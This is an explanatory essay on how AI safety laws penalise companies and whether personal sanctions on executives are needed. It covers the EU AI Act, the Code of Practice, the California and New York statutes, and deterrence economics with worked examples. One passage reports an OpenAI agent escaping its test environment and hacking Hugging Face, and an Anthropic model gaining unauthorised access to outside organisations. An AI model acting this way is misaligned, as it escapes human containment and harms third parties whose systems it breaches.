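# Corporate fines and personal sanctions in enforcing responsibility for AI risk

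## What do AI laws require of companies, and whom do they punish?

Since 2024, the European Union and several US states have adopted laws on the safety of the most capable AI models. These laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train such models and pass a threshold of computing power or revenue. In general, a frontier developer must work out what serious harm its models could cause, act to reduce it, and report to a public authority when something goes badly wrong. If it fails to do this, the authority can seek a penalty, which the company itself nearly always owes.

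Companies act through people, though. Somebody at the firm decides how long to test a model, whether a worrying result should delay a release, and how much to spend on security. The debate over whether the law should penalize those people as well as the company is much older than AI. A *corporate fine* is a monetary penalty on the company, not on anyone who works for it. A *personal sanction* falls on an individual, and may be a fine, an order to pay damages, a ban from office or a criminal sentence. A *named duty* is a responsibility that a law, a code or a company document assigns to an identified person or post.

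Named duties and personal sanctions are different but easily confused. If a company's safety policy makes the head of research responsible for the risks of a new model, that person has a named duty. The employer decides whether to punish them for neglecting it, unless a law adds a personal sanction.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The part that matters most for frontier developers covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many different tasks and which other firms can build into their products. The duties fall on the model's *provider*, which is roughly whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

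Every provider must produce some documents, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must do much more, because their models may carry *systemic risk*, which in the Act means large-scale harm that could spread widely and is specific to models with such high capabilities. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

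The extra duties are in Article 55. As the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents, and report them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay;
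- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

Article 55 makes the provider responsible for testing, mitigation, reporting and security, but does not specify who inside the company must do the work. A provider could assign it all to one executive or spread it over forty teams and comply either way, as long as the work was adequate.

### The fine in Article 101

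Under *Article 101*, the European Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these duties. Member states have no part in this because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models.

The maximum fine is EUR 15 million for companies with a turnover of up to EUR 500 million. Above that turnover the percentage limit applies, so a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion faces a maximum of EUR 300 million. In setting the actual amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be both proportionate and dissuasive.

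To impose a fine, the Commission must also find that the provider intentionally or negligently did one of the following: infringed the relevant provisions of the Act; failed to answer a request for information, or answered it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly; failed to comply with a measure the Commission had requested; or refused access to a model the Commission wanted to evaluate.

Article 101 has no rule on whose state of mind counts as the company's. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that an authority can fine a company without first attributing the infringement to an identified person or showing that management knew of it. If the Court took the same approach to Article 101, the Commission could fine a developer without settling which of its executives was to blame.

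Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a redline of the amended law, includes the Article 91 rule on requests for information. When the Commission asks a company for information, the people with legal authority to represent the company must supply it. If the answer is misleading, Article 101 makes the provider liable for the fine, and the director who signed the letter owes nothing under the Act.

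Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

When setting a fine under Article 101, the Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice. The article leaves open how much weight they get. The natural reading is that a company that made serious commitments and kept them should pay less. A company that made a commitment and ignored it might pay more, but the wording does not settle this.

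### Article 99 and the EUR 35 million figure

Other parts of the AI Act work differently. Under Article 99 each member state lays down its own penalties for infringements by *operators*, a group that takes in providers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors, authorised representatives and *deployers*, which are organisations or people using an AI system in a professional capacity. National rules may include warnings and non-monetary measures as well as fines, but the Act fixes some of the ceilings. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* has them, these are:

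- EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for the practices that Article 5 prohibits outright, such as harmful manipulation;
- EUR 15 million or 3% for a list of other duties;
- EUR 7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or incomplete information.

The higher figure in each pair applies to most companies, and the lower one applies to small companies. National authorities must also consider the operator's degree of responsibility, given the "technical and organisational measures" it has taken. Article 101 does not contain an equivalent requirement.

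Since the July 2026 amendments, the AI Office can itself impose such penalties on some operators, mainly when the same company provides both an AI system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

The AI Act's EUR 35 million ceiling applies to fines for prohibited practices, not for neglecting systemic risk, and the operator is liable. Some press reports have wrongly taken the figure to mean that the Act fines executives up to that amount. Neither Article 99 nor Article 101 creates a penalty for someone because they are a director, manager or employee of the company that broke the rules.

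There is a grain of truth in the reports. Under Article 3 a provider can be "a natural or legal person", and so can a deployer. Somebody who builds an AI system alone and puts it on the market under their own name is a provider, and could be fined as one. That person pays for being the provider, however, and the chief executive of an incorporated developer is not the provider of its models. For frontier models the point is close to academic, given what it costs to train one. (Some national laws may reach managers by other routes, but that is not the AI Act's doing.)

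### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short and gives compliance teams little detail on how to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks." That detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but only the safety and security chapter concerns systemic risk.

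The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta was not on the Commission's list of signatories in April 2026.

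A company that does not sign the code of practice must still meet every obligation in Article 55. It must show what the Act calls "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The company can choose how to organise its work on systemic risk, provided it can persuade the Commission that the result is adequate.

Under Commitment 8 of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), titled "Systemic risk responsibility allocation", signatories commit to defining clear responsibilities for systemic risk at all levels of the organisation, giving the people who hold those responsibilities adequate resources, and promoting a healthy risk culture.

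The measure on responsibilities is the most specific. It divides the work into four kinds and indicates who would normally hold each:

- **Oversight** means supervising the company's processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. It belongs with a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or with another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks themselves, along with the response to serious incidents. It belongs with the executives who run the activities that create the risk, for instance the head of research or the head of product. They in turn assign parts of it to operational managers.
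- **Support and monitoring** means helping the owners manage risk and checking how they do it, which includes conducting risk assessments. A chief risk officer might hold this. Whoever does must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** means telling the board, or another independent body, whether the whole arrangement is adequate. This is work for a head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate.

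This structure, familiar from banking, separates the person who wants to ship the product from the person who checks the risk, and both from the person who tells the board whether the checks are good enough. A signatory that follows the suggested allocation in full can presume it has met the measure. Smaller companies get simpler versions.

Resources under Commitment 8 cover staff, money, access to information and computing power. The need for computing power is specific to AI, because a safety team cannot run its evaluations without time on the company's chips. Signs of a healthy risk culture include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, room for staff to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and no retaliation against people who report problems.

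Signatories must also put this allocation in writing. Each one writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it manages systemic risk, which must include the assignment of responsibilities, according to a summary of the Code, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories must give the AI Office the complete, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The evaluation group METR has drafted a model framework for an imaginary developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), in which the part on risk responsibility has one heading for each of the three measures.

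The Commission should therefore be able to see which posts at a signatory hold which responsibilities. Commitment 8 produces named duties or something close to them, since a company could assign a responsibility only to a committee. Neither the Code nor the AI Act attaches personal sanctions to these duties, so a head of research who neglects the risks that the framework assigns to that post faces no penalty under either.

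Breaking a commitment in the Code is not even a ground for fining the company under Article 101, which requires an infringement of the Act itself. But the AI Office monitors whether signatories keep to the Code, and a signatory with no working allocation of responsibility would find it harder to show that it meets Article 55. The Commission could also count that failure against the signatory when setting the amount of a fine.

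### Three American states

In the United States, the binding rules on frontier models come from the states, because Congress has introduced bills on the subject but has not yet passed one.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, and the defendant is the developer. SB 53's only requirement about responsibility within the firm is that the framework describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows its own processes, which a developer can do without naming anybody.

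New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), as first passed by the legislature in June 2025, required large developers to adopt a safety and security protocol. Among other things, the protocol had to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, which neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

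Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The March 2026 amendment dropped the requirement to designate senior personnel and cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, to $1 million and $3 million. It did not remove any personal penalties, because the original bill had none. If a designated officer had failed at the job, the company could have been fined up to $10 million, but the officer would have faced no penalty under the act.

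Illinois's SB 315 likewise directs its penalties at the developer and not at the people who run it.

| Law | Who owes the penalty | Who pursues it | Maximum | Named duty inside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101 | Provider of the model | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | None in the Act; Commitment 8 for signatories of the Code |
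| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Large developer | Attorney General | $10 million, then $30 million | Senior personnel responsible for compliance |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Large frontier developer | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

The gap between the European and American maximum fines is large, and it widens as companies grow. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, California's threshold, a single maximum penalty under SB 53 is 0.2% of revenue, and for one with $10 billion it is 0.01%. The European ceiling is 3% of revenue regardless of company size. Penalties under the state laws can add up, so a developer with many violations might owe more, but it would take about 300 maximum penalties in California to equal 3% of $10 billion.

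### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office quickly took its first formal step, sending requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents general-purpose model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

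Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the EU's requests for information from AI companies in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models from theft by humans or by an AI, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that doesn't answer a request can expect a second one, then a fine for failing to respond. The Commission can also evaluate models itself or require a company to take specific measures.

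In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) says that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

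It is not clear that the Act covers what happened. Constantin cites lawyers who think its research exemption covers testing. Their reading has decent support in the text, since Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the same article keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the law, and Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that stem from development. The exemption's drafters probably did not consider whether an agent that breaks out of a laboratory test and into another company's servers has entered real world conditions. If the exemption does apply, Article 101 provides no penalty for the incidents themselves, although a company could still be penalized for giving the Commission misleading answers.

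By late November the Commission had again contacted OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The newsletter also covers an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, removal of models from the market and fines. As of early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly announced a fine against any developer under Article 101.

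## When does a fine on the company change what its leaders do?

There have been no fines under Article 101 yet, so nobody can measure how they affect the decisions of AI executives. But economists have studied the general problem since the 1960s, and their models show fairly clearly when a corporate fine should influence the people who run a company.

### The deterrence condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if they expect to be better off than they would be by spending their time and money on something else. Let Y be the person's income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, p the probability of conviction, and U the person's utility, meaning how much they value an outcome. The expected utility of the offence is then

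pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

The first term covers the case where the offender is caught, and the second the case where they get away with it. For somebody who is neutral about risk and cares only about the average outcome, this simplifies a good deal. Write F for the fine and G for what the offender gains compared with obeying the law. The fine deters if

pF ≥ G.

If a company would gain $1 million from a breach and has a 25% chance of being fined, the fine must be at least $4 million to offset that gain on average. In general, the fine must be at least G/p, where G is the gain and p is the probability of being fined, so halving the probability doubles the minimum fine.

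How much a fine deters someone also depends on their attitude to risk. A person who dislikes risk is deterred by a smaller fine than the formula suggests, and responds more to a percentage increase in the penalty than to the same percentage increase in the chance of conviction. A person who likes risk needs a larger fine than the formula suggests, and responds more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty. Becker cited estimates for seven felonies, including burglary and robbery, which suggested that offenders on balance like risk, but these are weak evidence about the head of an AI company. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee 1981) reviewed role-playing experiments in which business people took riskier decisions in small groups than they did alone. Coffee found the result perplexing and thought the groups might have been more optimistic about their chances. Whether the groups liked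 risk more or were more optimistic, a rare but enormous fine might deter a management team less than its expected value implies.

For an AI developer, p combines the probabilities that the regulator learns of the breach, decides to act and proves its case, and that the fine survives an appeal. Suppose the regulator has a 60% chance of learning about a breach, a 70% chance of then imposing a fine, and a 70% chance of winning the appeal. p is then about 0.29, even though none of the three probabilities is especially low.

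### Why a corporate fine might be enough

In the simple condition, the company receives the gain and pays the fine, but people make its decisions. According to Coffee, the Chicago School of law and economics has long held that this doesn't matter much, because a company facing a large enough fine will discipline its own staff. The company is also better placed than the state to do this, since it already supervises its employees, can act without meeting a court's standards of proof, and can usually dismiss somebody on suspicion.

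Lewis Kornhauser developed a more general version in 1982, which Sykes set out and criticised two years later in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*. If the law makes a company pay for its engineer's mistake, the company can write a contract that requires the engineer to reimburse it. If the law makes the engineer pay instead, the company can promise to cover the cost. They can divide the loss the same way under either rule, so it shouldn't matter which of them the law makes pay.

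This works only if the engineer has enough money to pay in full, and if writing and enforcing such contracts costs little. Sykes doubted that these conditions usually hold, and cited work from 1948 and 1954 which found that employers very rarely used their right to recover damages from employees. That evidence is old, but Sykes's reasons for it still make sense: suing an employee is expensive, and the employee may have little to take.

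The size of the penalty a company needs to control its staff also depends on what it can observe. If it can cheaply observe how staff behave, it can give an instruction and threaten to dismiss anyone who ignores it. A fairly small penalty is enough, because anyone who disobeys is almost certain to receive it. If the company can see only whether an accident happened, it has to tie pay to accidents. The penalties then have to be much larger, and staff who dislike risk will want higher pay to accept them.

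AI developers have both kinds of problem. Management can easily check whether a team ran the required evaluations before a release, but has much more difficulty telling how thoroughly the team looked for a result that would have delayed the launch. A corporate fine therefore seems more likely to work through internal discipline when a team skips evaluations than when it runs them without looking hard for problems.

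### When the company cannot pay enough

Coffee's "deterrence trap" arises when the fine needed to deter a crime is more than the company can pay. If a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime and had an 8% chance of being caught, the fine would need to be $12.5 million. Setting it even higher would not help, because the company can't lose more than the $10 million it has. For the same company and gain, no fine can deter the crime if the chance of being caught is below 10%.

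Coffee thought the chance of detection would often be low, particularly for safety and environmental offences. Price-fixing involves several companies and many people, any of whom might expose it, whereas a safety violation can stay inside one firm and often depends on a judgment that the people involved can justify to themselves.

The same limit applies to compensation for harm. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it could not pay the damages a court might award. Such a defendant has too little reason to be careful, because part of the loss will fall on someone else. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power because the worst accidents in both could exceed any industry's ability to compensate the victims. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available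 to the industry, but the damage from an accident could exceed that cap. Shareholders do not make up the difference because, as Coffee points out in *Crime and the Corporation*, limited liability always caps what the law can take from them.

For most AI developers, statutory caps keep fines well below the amount that would bankrupt them. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could probably survive a fine several times the 3% maximum set by Article 101.

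Regulators and courts also tend to set fines well below the maximum. Coffee argues that judges hold back because they know a heavy fine hurts people who had nothing to do with the offence: first shareholders, then creditors, then workers whom the company lays off, and customers if it can raise its prices. In the electrical equipment conspiracy of the 1950s, then the best-known price-fixing case in American history, the average corporate fine was $16,550. General Electric paid the most, $437,500, which was less than 0.3% of its net profit for the year.

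The small settlement in a 1980 case against Bassett, a furniture manufacturer, is harder to defend. Several infants had strangled in its cribs. The law allowed a penalty of $1 million and the company had annual sales of $281 million, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission settled for $175,000 in return for Bassett's agreement to advertise the defect and provide free repair kits. The Commission's majority apparently worried that a larger penalty would delay the repairs. A regulator that needs an AI developer's help to contain a dangerous model could easily be in the same position.

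### When the company cannot punish its staff enough

A company may be rich enough to pay for all the harm it causes and still be unable to make its employees careful. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) shows this with a simple example.

An accident would cause $500,000 of harm. Its probability is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care. Taking care requires effort equivalent to $2,000 for the employee, but it is worthwhile because it reduces the expected harm by $15,000. The company is liable for the whole $500,000 and therefore wants its employee to take care. But the largest penalty it can impose after an accident is to withhold the year's wages, about $32,000. Carelessness raises the chance of losing those wages by three percentage points, an average loss of about $970. The employee is careless because this loss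 is smaller than the $2,000 of effort that care requires.

If the state fines the employee $100,000 after an accident, the employee stands to lose about $133,000 in wages and the fine. Carelessness then costs the employee $4,000 on average, so the employee is better off taking care. The company has to offer a higher wage to make up for the risk of the fine, but its total cost per unit of output still falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because it has far fewer accidents to pay for.

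In this model a larger corporate fine would not help, since the company is already punishing the employee as much as it can. Polinsky and Shavell allow that a larger fine might still help in some cases, by leading the company to monitor its staff more closely or to pay them more than the market rate so that they have more to lose. The second exception could be important in AI, because a developer that pays its researchers partly in shares, and can cancel the shares of anyone who breaks its safety rules, can threaten them with a much larger loss than a year's wages.

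Polinsky and Shavell favour basing personal fines on fault. An employee who meets the required standard of care then owes nothing, while one who falls just short owes the full amount, so even a limited fine gives employees a strong reason to meet the standard. The scheme's weakness is that courts can make mistakes, and employees who fear being wrongly found negligent may become too cautious or avoid useful work altogether.

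Employees may break the law because of pressure from above, as well as to save effort. In Coffee's example, head office sets a profit target and leaves the means to a manager, who expects to be dismissed if the division misses it. Suppose breaking the law carries a 40% chance that the authorities catch the company, while obeying it carries a 50% chance that the manager is dismissed. The company would probably not want to risk being caught, but the manager may well take that risk, because a corporate fine hurts the manager only indirectly and dismissal hurts a great deal.

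In the 1970s, Ford engineers tampered with cars undergoing federal emissions tests, and the company paid $7 million in civil and criminal penalties. Coffee doubts that senior management approved, even tacitly, if only because the tampering could not have gone undetected for long.

A company may also have nobody who can discipline its founder. Coffee found hardly any evidence that companies punish even ordinary senior executives internally. In the case studies he cites, companies dismissed convicted executives only when they went to prison, and not always then. A founder who controls the votes, or whose departure would cause half the research staff to leave, is in an even stronger position.

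### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a turnover of $50 billion. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of turnover, so the maximum is $1.5 billion. If the developer releases a model some months early, without the testing the law requires, the company's value will rise by $4 billion, but it will have a 30% chance of paying the maximum fine.

The expected fine is 0.3 × $1.5 billion, or $450 million, roughly a ninth of the gain. To deter the company, the fine would have to be about $13.3 billion, which is 27% of turnover. Even if the company were certain to pay the maximum, it would still be $2.5 billion better off, so better detection would not solve the problem either.

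A founder who owns 2% of the shares would get $80 million of the gain and bear $9 million of the expected fine, which leaves $71 million. To offset that, a personal sanction that also has a probability of 0.3 would have to be as bad for the founder as losing about $237 million. For a manager who owns no shares and will receive a $200,000 bonus if the model ships early, a sanction as bad as losing about $670,000 is enough.

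| | Gain from early release | Expected loss from the corporate fine | Penalty needed to deter, if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $4 billion | $450 million | Corporate fine of $13.3 billion |
| Founder with 2% of the shares | $80 million | $9 million | Personal sanction worth $237 million |
| Manager with a $200,000 bonus | $200,000 | None | Personal sanction worth $670,000 |

Suppose the regulator could fine any responsible individual up to $1 million. At the same probability of a fine, this would cost each of them $300,000 on average. That is more than the manager's bonus but about 0.4% of what the founder stands to make. A modest personal fine therefore barely affects founders and most affects their employees, who probably had less say in the decision.

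Deterring managers could still be useful, because a founder cannot release a model alone. If enough managers refuse to sign off, the release will have to wait. But the company can offset a fine of this size by raising the manager's bonus from $200,000 to a little over $300,000. Doing this for a hundred managers would cost about $10 million, against a gain of $4 billion. It would work even if the law forbade the company to pay the fines itself.

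In this example, the founder's financial interests match the company's. The founder receives 2% of the gain and bears 2% of the fine, so a corporate fine large enough to deter the company would also deter the founder, whatever the size of the stake. At a probability of 0.3, the maximum fine is enough whenever the gain is below $450 million, or 0.9% of turnover. The fine in the example is too small to deter any shareholder, and a personal sanction on the founder would be making up for the low cap. But a founder may also care about being first to a major advance or keeping control of the company. Other shareholders do not share in those rewards, and a corporate fine that only cancels the financial gain would leave those rewards intact.

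The personal sanction need not be a fine. Becker converts every punishment into the amount of money the offender would consider equally bad, and notes that a prison sentence of a given length generally costs people more if they could earn more outside. A ban from running the company might similarly hurt a founder far more than a middle manager, whereas a fixed fine takes the same sum from both. But a founder would keep their shares, so it is unclear whether they would consider a ban as bad as losing $237 million. Prison is expensive for society as well as for the prisoner. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) treat it as a second-best option for when a person's limited wealth or a legal maximum keeps fines too low to work.

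Penalties on the scale of those in the American state laws are very small compared with the gain. A $1 million penalty at the same probability has an expected cost to the company of $300,000, about 1/13,000 of the gain, and the founder's share of that cost is $6,000. A hundred such penalties would have an expected cost of $30 million, still less than 1% of the gain.

The example leaves out some costs of breaking the law. Customers may leave, and the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, which would reduce the gain. People who are harmed may also sue for damages, which caps on fines do not limit. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) regards liability for severe harm as what would give the proposal's other duties consequences. Khan criticizes OpenAI for stating it only as a general principle.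 But a developer that skips its tests and happens to cause no harm would face only the fine, because nobody would have grounds to sue for damages.

### How certain are large fines?

Undetected breaches leave no record, so the share that regulators detect is hard to estimate. There is better information about what happens after a regulator announces a fine. Ireland is a useful case because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there and its Data Protection Commission has imposed some of the largest fines under EU privacy law.

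The Data Protection Commission has imposed fines totalling €4.04 billion and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to *Fines*, a table it updated in April 2026. Eleven fines on large platforms account for more than 99% of the total, and the companies are appealing against all of them. They include fines of €1.2 billion on Meta in May 2023 and €530 million on TikTok in April 2025. The largest fine the regulator has collected is €17 million, also from Meta. Most of the others it has collected were from banks, charities and public bodies, and some were for a few thousand euros.

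The share of fines collected has hardly changed. The Irish Times' *Data watchdog collects only €19.9m out of €3.26bn in fines levied* (2024) put it at 0.6% at the end of October 2024. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026), using freedom-of-information data, reported that by January 2026 the regulator had imposed almost €800 million more in fines but had collected only about €20 million in total.

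These figures look worse than they are. Under Irish law, a fine is not payable until a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection, so the companies are using a procedure the law allows. Many may eventually pay in full, so 0.005 is the wrong value for the probability of punishment in Becker's formula.

Still, delay reduces what a fine costs the company. WhatsApp's €225 million fine, imposed in August 2021, was still under appeal in April 2026. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money and owes no interest on the fine, a $1.5 billion fine paid after five years costs it about $930 million in today's terms. The same discount would cut the expected fine in the worked example from $450 million to about $280 million. An executive who expects to have left by then may discount the fine even more.

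Companies may have to pay fines under Article 101 sooner. The European Commission imposes these fines, and under the EU treaties, challenging a Commission decision before the Court of Justice does not automatically suspend it, though the Court can order a suspension. The Irish record is therefore better evidence of how readily large technology companies contest fines than of how long an AI developer could delay paying one.

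### The case for keeping the penalty on the company

The best argument for corporate fines is probably that the regulator doesn't have to prove which individual was at fault. Dozens of people may contribute to the release of a model, and each can say that somebody else made the decision. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that it can be hard to establish individual responsibility within a team. If the *Deutsche Wohnen* approach carries over to AI fines, the Commission can fine a company without identifying the person responsible.

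In the deterrence condition, p is therefore higher for the company than for any one person in it. Suppose the company in the example still has a 0.3 chance of paying, but the founder and the manager each have only a 0.1 chance of a personal sanction. To deter them, the sanction now has to be equivalent to a loss of $710 million for the founder and $2 million for the manager. Personal sanctions that look severe could easily deter less than a corporate fine that the regulator can actually impose.

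Defenders of corporate fines also argue that shareholders, who lose money when the company pays, can replace the managers responsible. This is plausible for a company with dispersed ownership and an independent board, but less so for some of the largest AI developers. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Coffee adds that American courts made it very difficult for shareholders to recover a fine from the executives who caused it.

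Even shareholders who have the power to dismiss the founder need a reason to use it. In the worked example, the early release leaves them $3.55 billion better off on average, so they would be more likely to reward the founder than to dismiss them. Shareholder pressure can support a corporate fine that already makes the breach unprofitable, but it cannot make up for a fine that is too small to do so.

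One response is to raise the fine. A law could set it at the company's gain divided by the probability of being caught, although somebody would have to estimate both. Coffee proposed that when a very large fine is necessary, the company should pay it in newly issued shares, which would go to a fund for victims of crime. The company keeps its cash, so workers and customers are less likely to suffer, and a court can set a much higher fine because a company's market value usually far exceeds the cash it can raise. The cost falls on shareholders, including executives who hold shares or options. In the example, a $13.3 billion fine paid in shares would cost the founder about $267 million. With a 0.3 probability of being caught, the founder's expected loss would be about $80 million, equal to the gain. Coffee also expected managers to fear that whoever bought the block of shares might take over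 the company, but a founder with majority control would have little reason to fear this.

Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on professional firms, such as accountancy partnerships, can discourage those firms from monitoring for misconduct. It is unclear how far this applies to AI developers, which are organised quite differently. A post on the New York University blog Compliance & Enforcement proposes replacing corporate fines for crimes with state-ordered reforms inside the company, on the grounds that fines have not influenced companies as hoped.

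Coffee concluded that the law has to punish both the company and the individual. If it punished only individuals, the company could keep the profits and go on pressing its managers for results. He imagines a manager who considers a criminal conviction three times as bad as losing the job, and who faces a 25% chance of conviction for paying a bribe and a 75% chance of dismissal for refusing. The two threats are then equal, so a little more pressure from above would lead the manager to pay the bribe. A corporate fine gives the company a reason to ease that pressure.

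Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, separate the question of how to divide liability between a company and its staff from the question of how to structure the company's share. On the first question, Polinsky and Shavell argue that if employees pay a fine whenever an accident happens, regardless of fault, the law should reduce the company's liability by the same amount, so that the two together equal the harm. Otherwise the company pays twice, once in damages and again in the higher wages its staff demand, and its products become too expensive. That reasoning assumes the company would otherwise pay for all the harm it causes. Where a legal cap holds the corporate fine far below both the harm and the gain, as in the worked example, there is no excess to deduct, and a personal sanction could be added to the full corporate fine.

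## Does naming a responsible person matter if only the company can be fined?

Before a law can punish an executive, somebody has to establish what that executive was responsible for. Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice has companies define these responsibilities but does not provide for punishing individuals, while New York's legislature deleted a similar designation from the RAISE Act. The central dispute about such provisions is whether naming people by itself changes how a company makes decisions or just produces job titles.

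### How a named duty could work by itself

Suppose a developer's head of safety thinks a model needs another month of testing. If the head of safety has no formal role in the release decision, the head of product can ignore that opinion. If the company's own rules require the head of safety to approve the risk assessment before release, the chief executive has to overrule the objection openly, and probably in writing, which many executives would rather not do. The Code provides a natural moment for such an objection in Measure 4.2, under which signatories decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model according to whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) cites this measure in comparing the Code with companies' own safety policies.

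Naming a responsible person can also keep a task from being missed when it concerns two teams. An AI agent that breaks out of its test environment is a problem for both the evaluation team and the security team, and each might reasonably assume that the other has checked that the environment is secure. A person responsible for containment will at least ask whether anyone has checked.

Assigning duties to named people also creates records. The Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 only for intentional or negligent conduct, and a memo in which the risk officer warned management that the tests were incomplete would be good evidence of negligence. The developer in the earlier example had a 30% chance of paying the maximum fine of $1.5 billion, for an expected cost of $450 million. If better records raised that chance to 40%, the expected cost would be $600 million. That increase would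 deter a breach worth $500 million, but $600 million is still far too little to deter one worth $4 billion.

Naming a responsible person also gives the regulator a contact. The company's legal representatives, who answer the Commission's formal requests, may never have read an evaluation. An official who knows which executive runs incident response can get a useful answer sooner, which could matter while a model is still causing harm.

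Finally, the company can reward or punish its own staff. It can tie the head of research's bonus to whether the required tests took place, or deny a promotion to a manager who skipped them. The manager's reputation may also suffer if people in the industry know whose job it was. But the company may not want to use bonuses and promotions this way if the breach is profitable.

### The charge of cosmetic compliance

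The best-known argument against relying on internal arrangements comes from American law, which in many fields reduces or removes a company's liability if it can show that it had an effective compliance programme. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argued that companies can easily copy the outward signs of an effective programme and that courts and regulators have trouble telling a copied programme from a real one, especially after the event. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore adopt these signs to reduce its liability and continue breaking the law.

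The federal guidelines for sentencing organisations show how this could happen. As Krawiec quotes them, a programme is effective if the company has reasonably designed, implemented and enforced it so that it will generally prevent and detect crime. Failing to prevent the crime being sentenced does not by itself prove the programme ineffective. This is sensible because no programme catches everything, but it leaves the court to judge the design, which is the part a company can most easily copy.

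Krawiec gives two reasons why a company might want an ineffective programme, and both apply to the developer in the example. Breaking the law may be profitable because penalties are too low or detection is too rare, or managers may benefit from misconduct while somebody else bears most of the losses.

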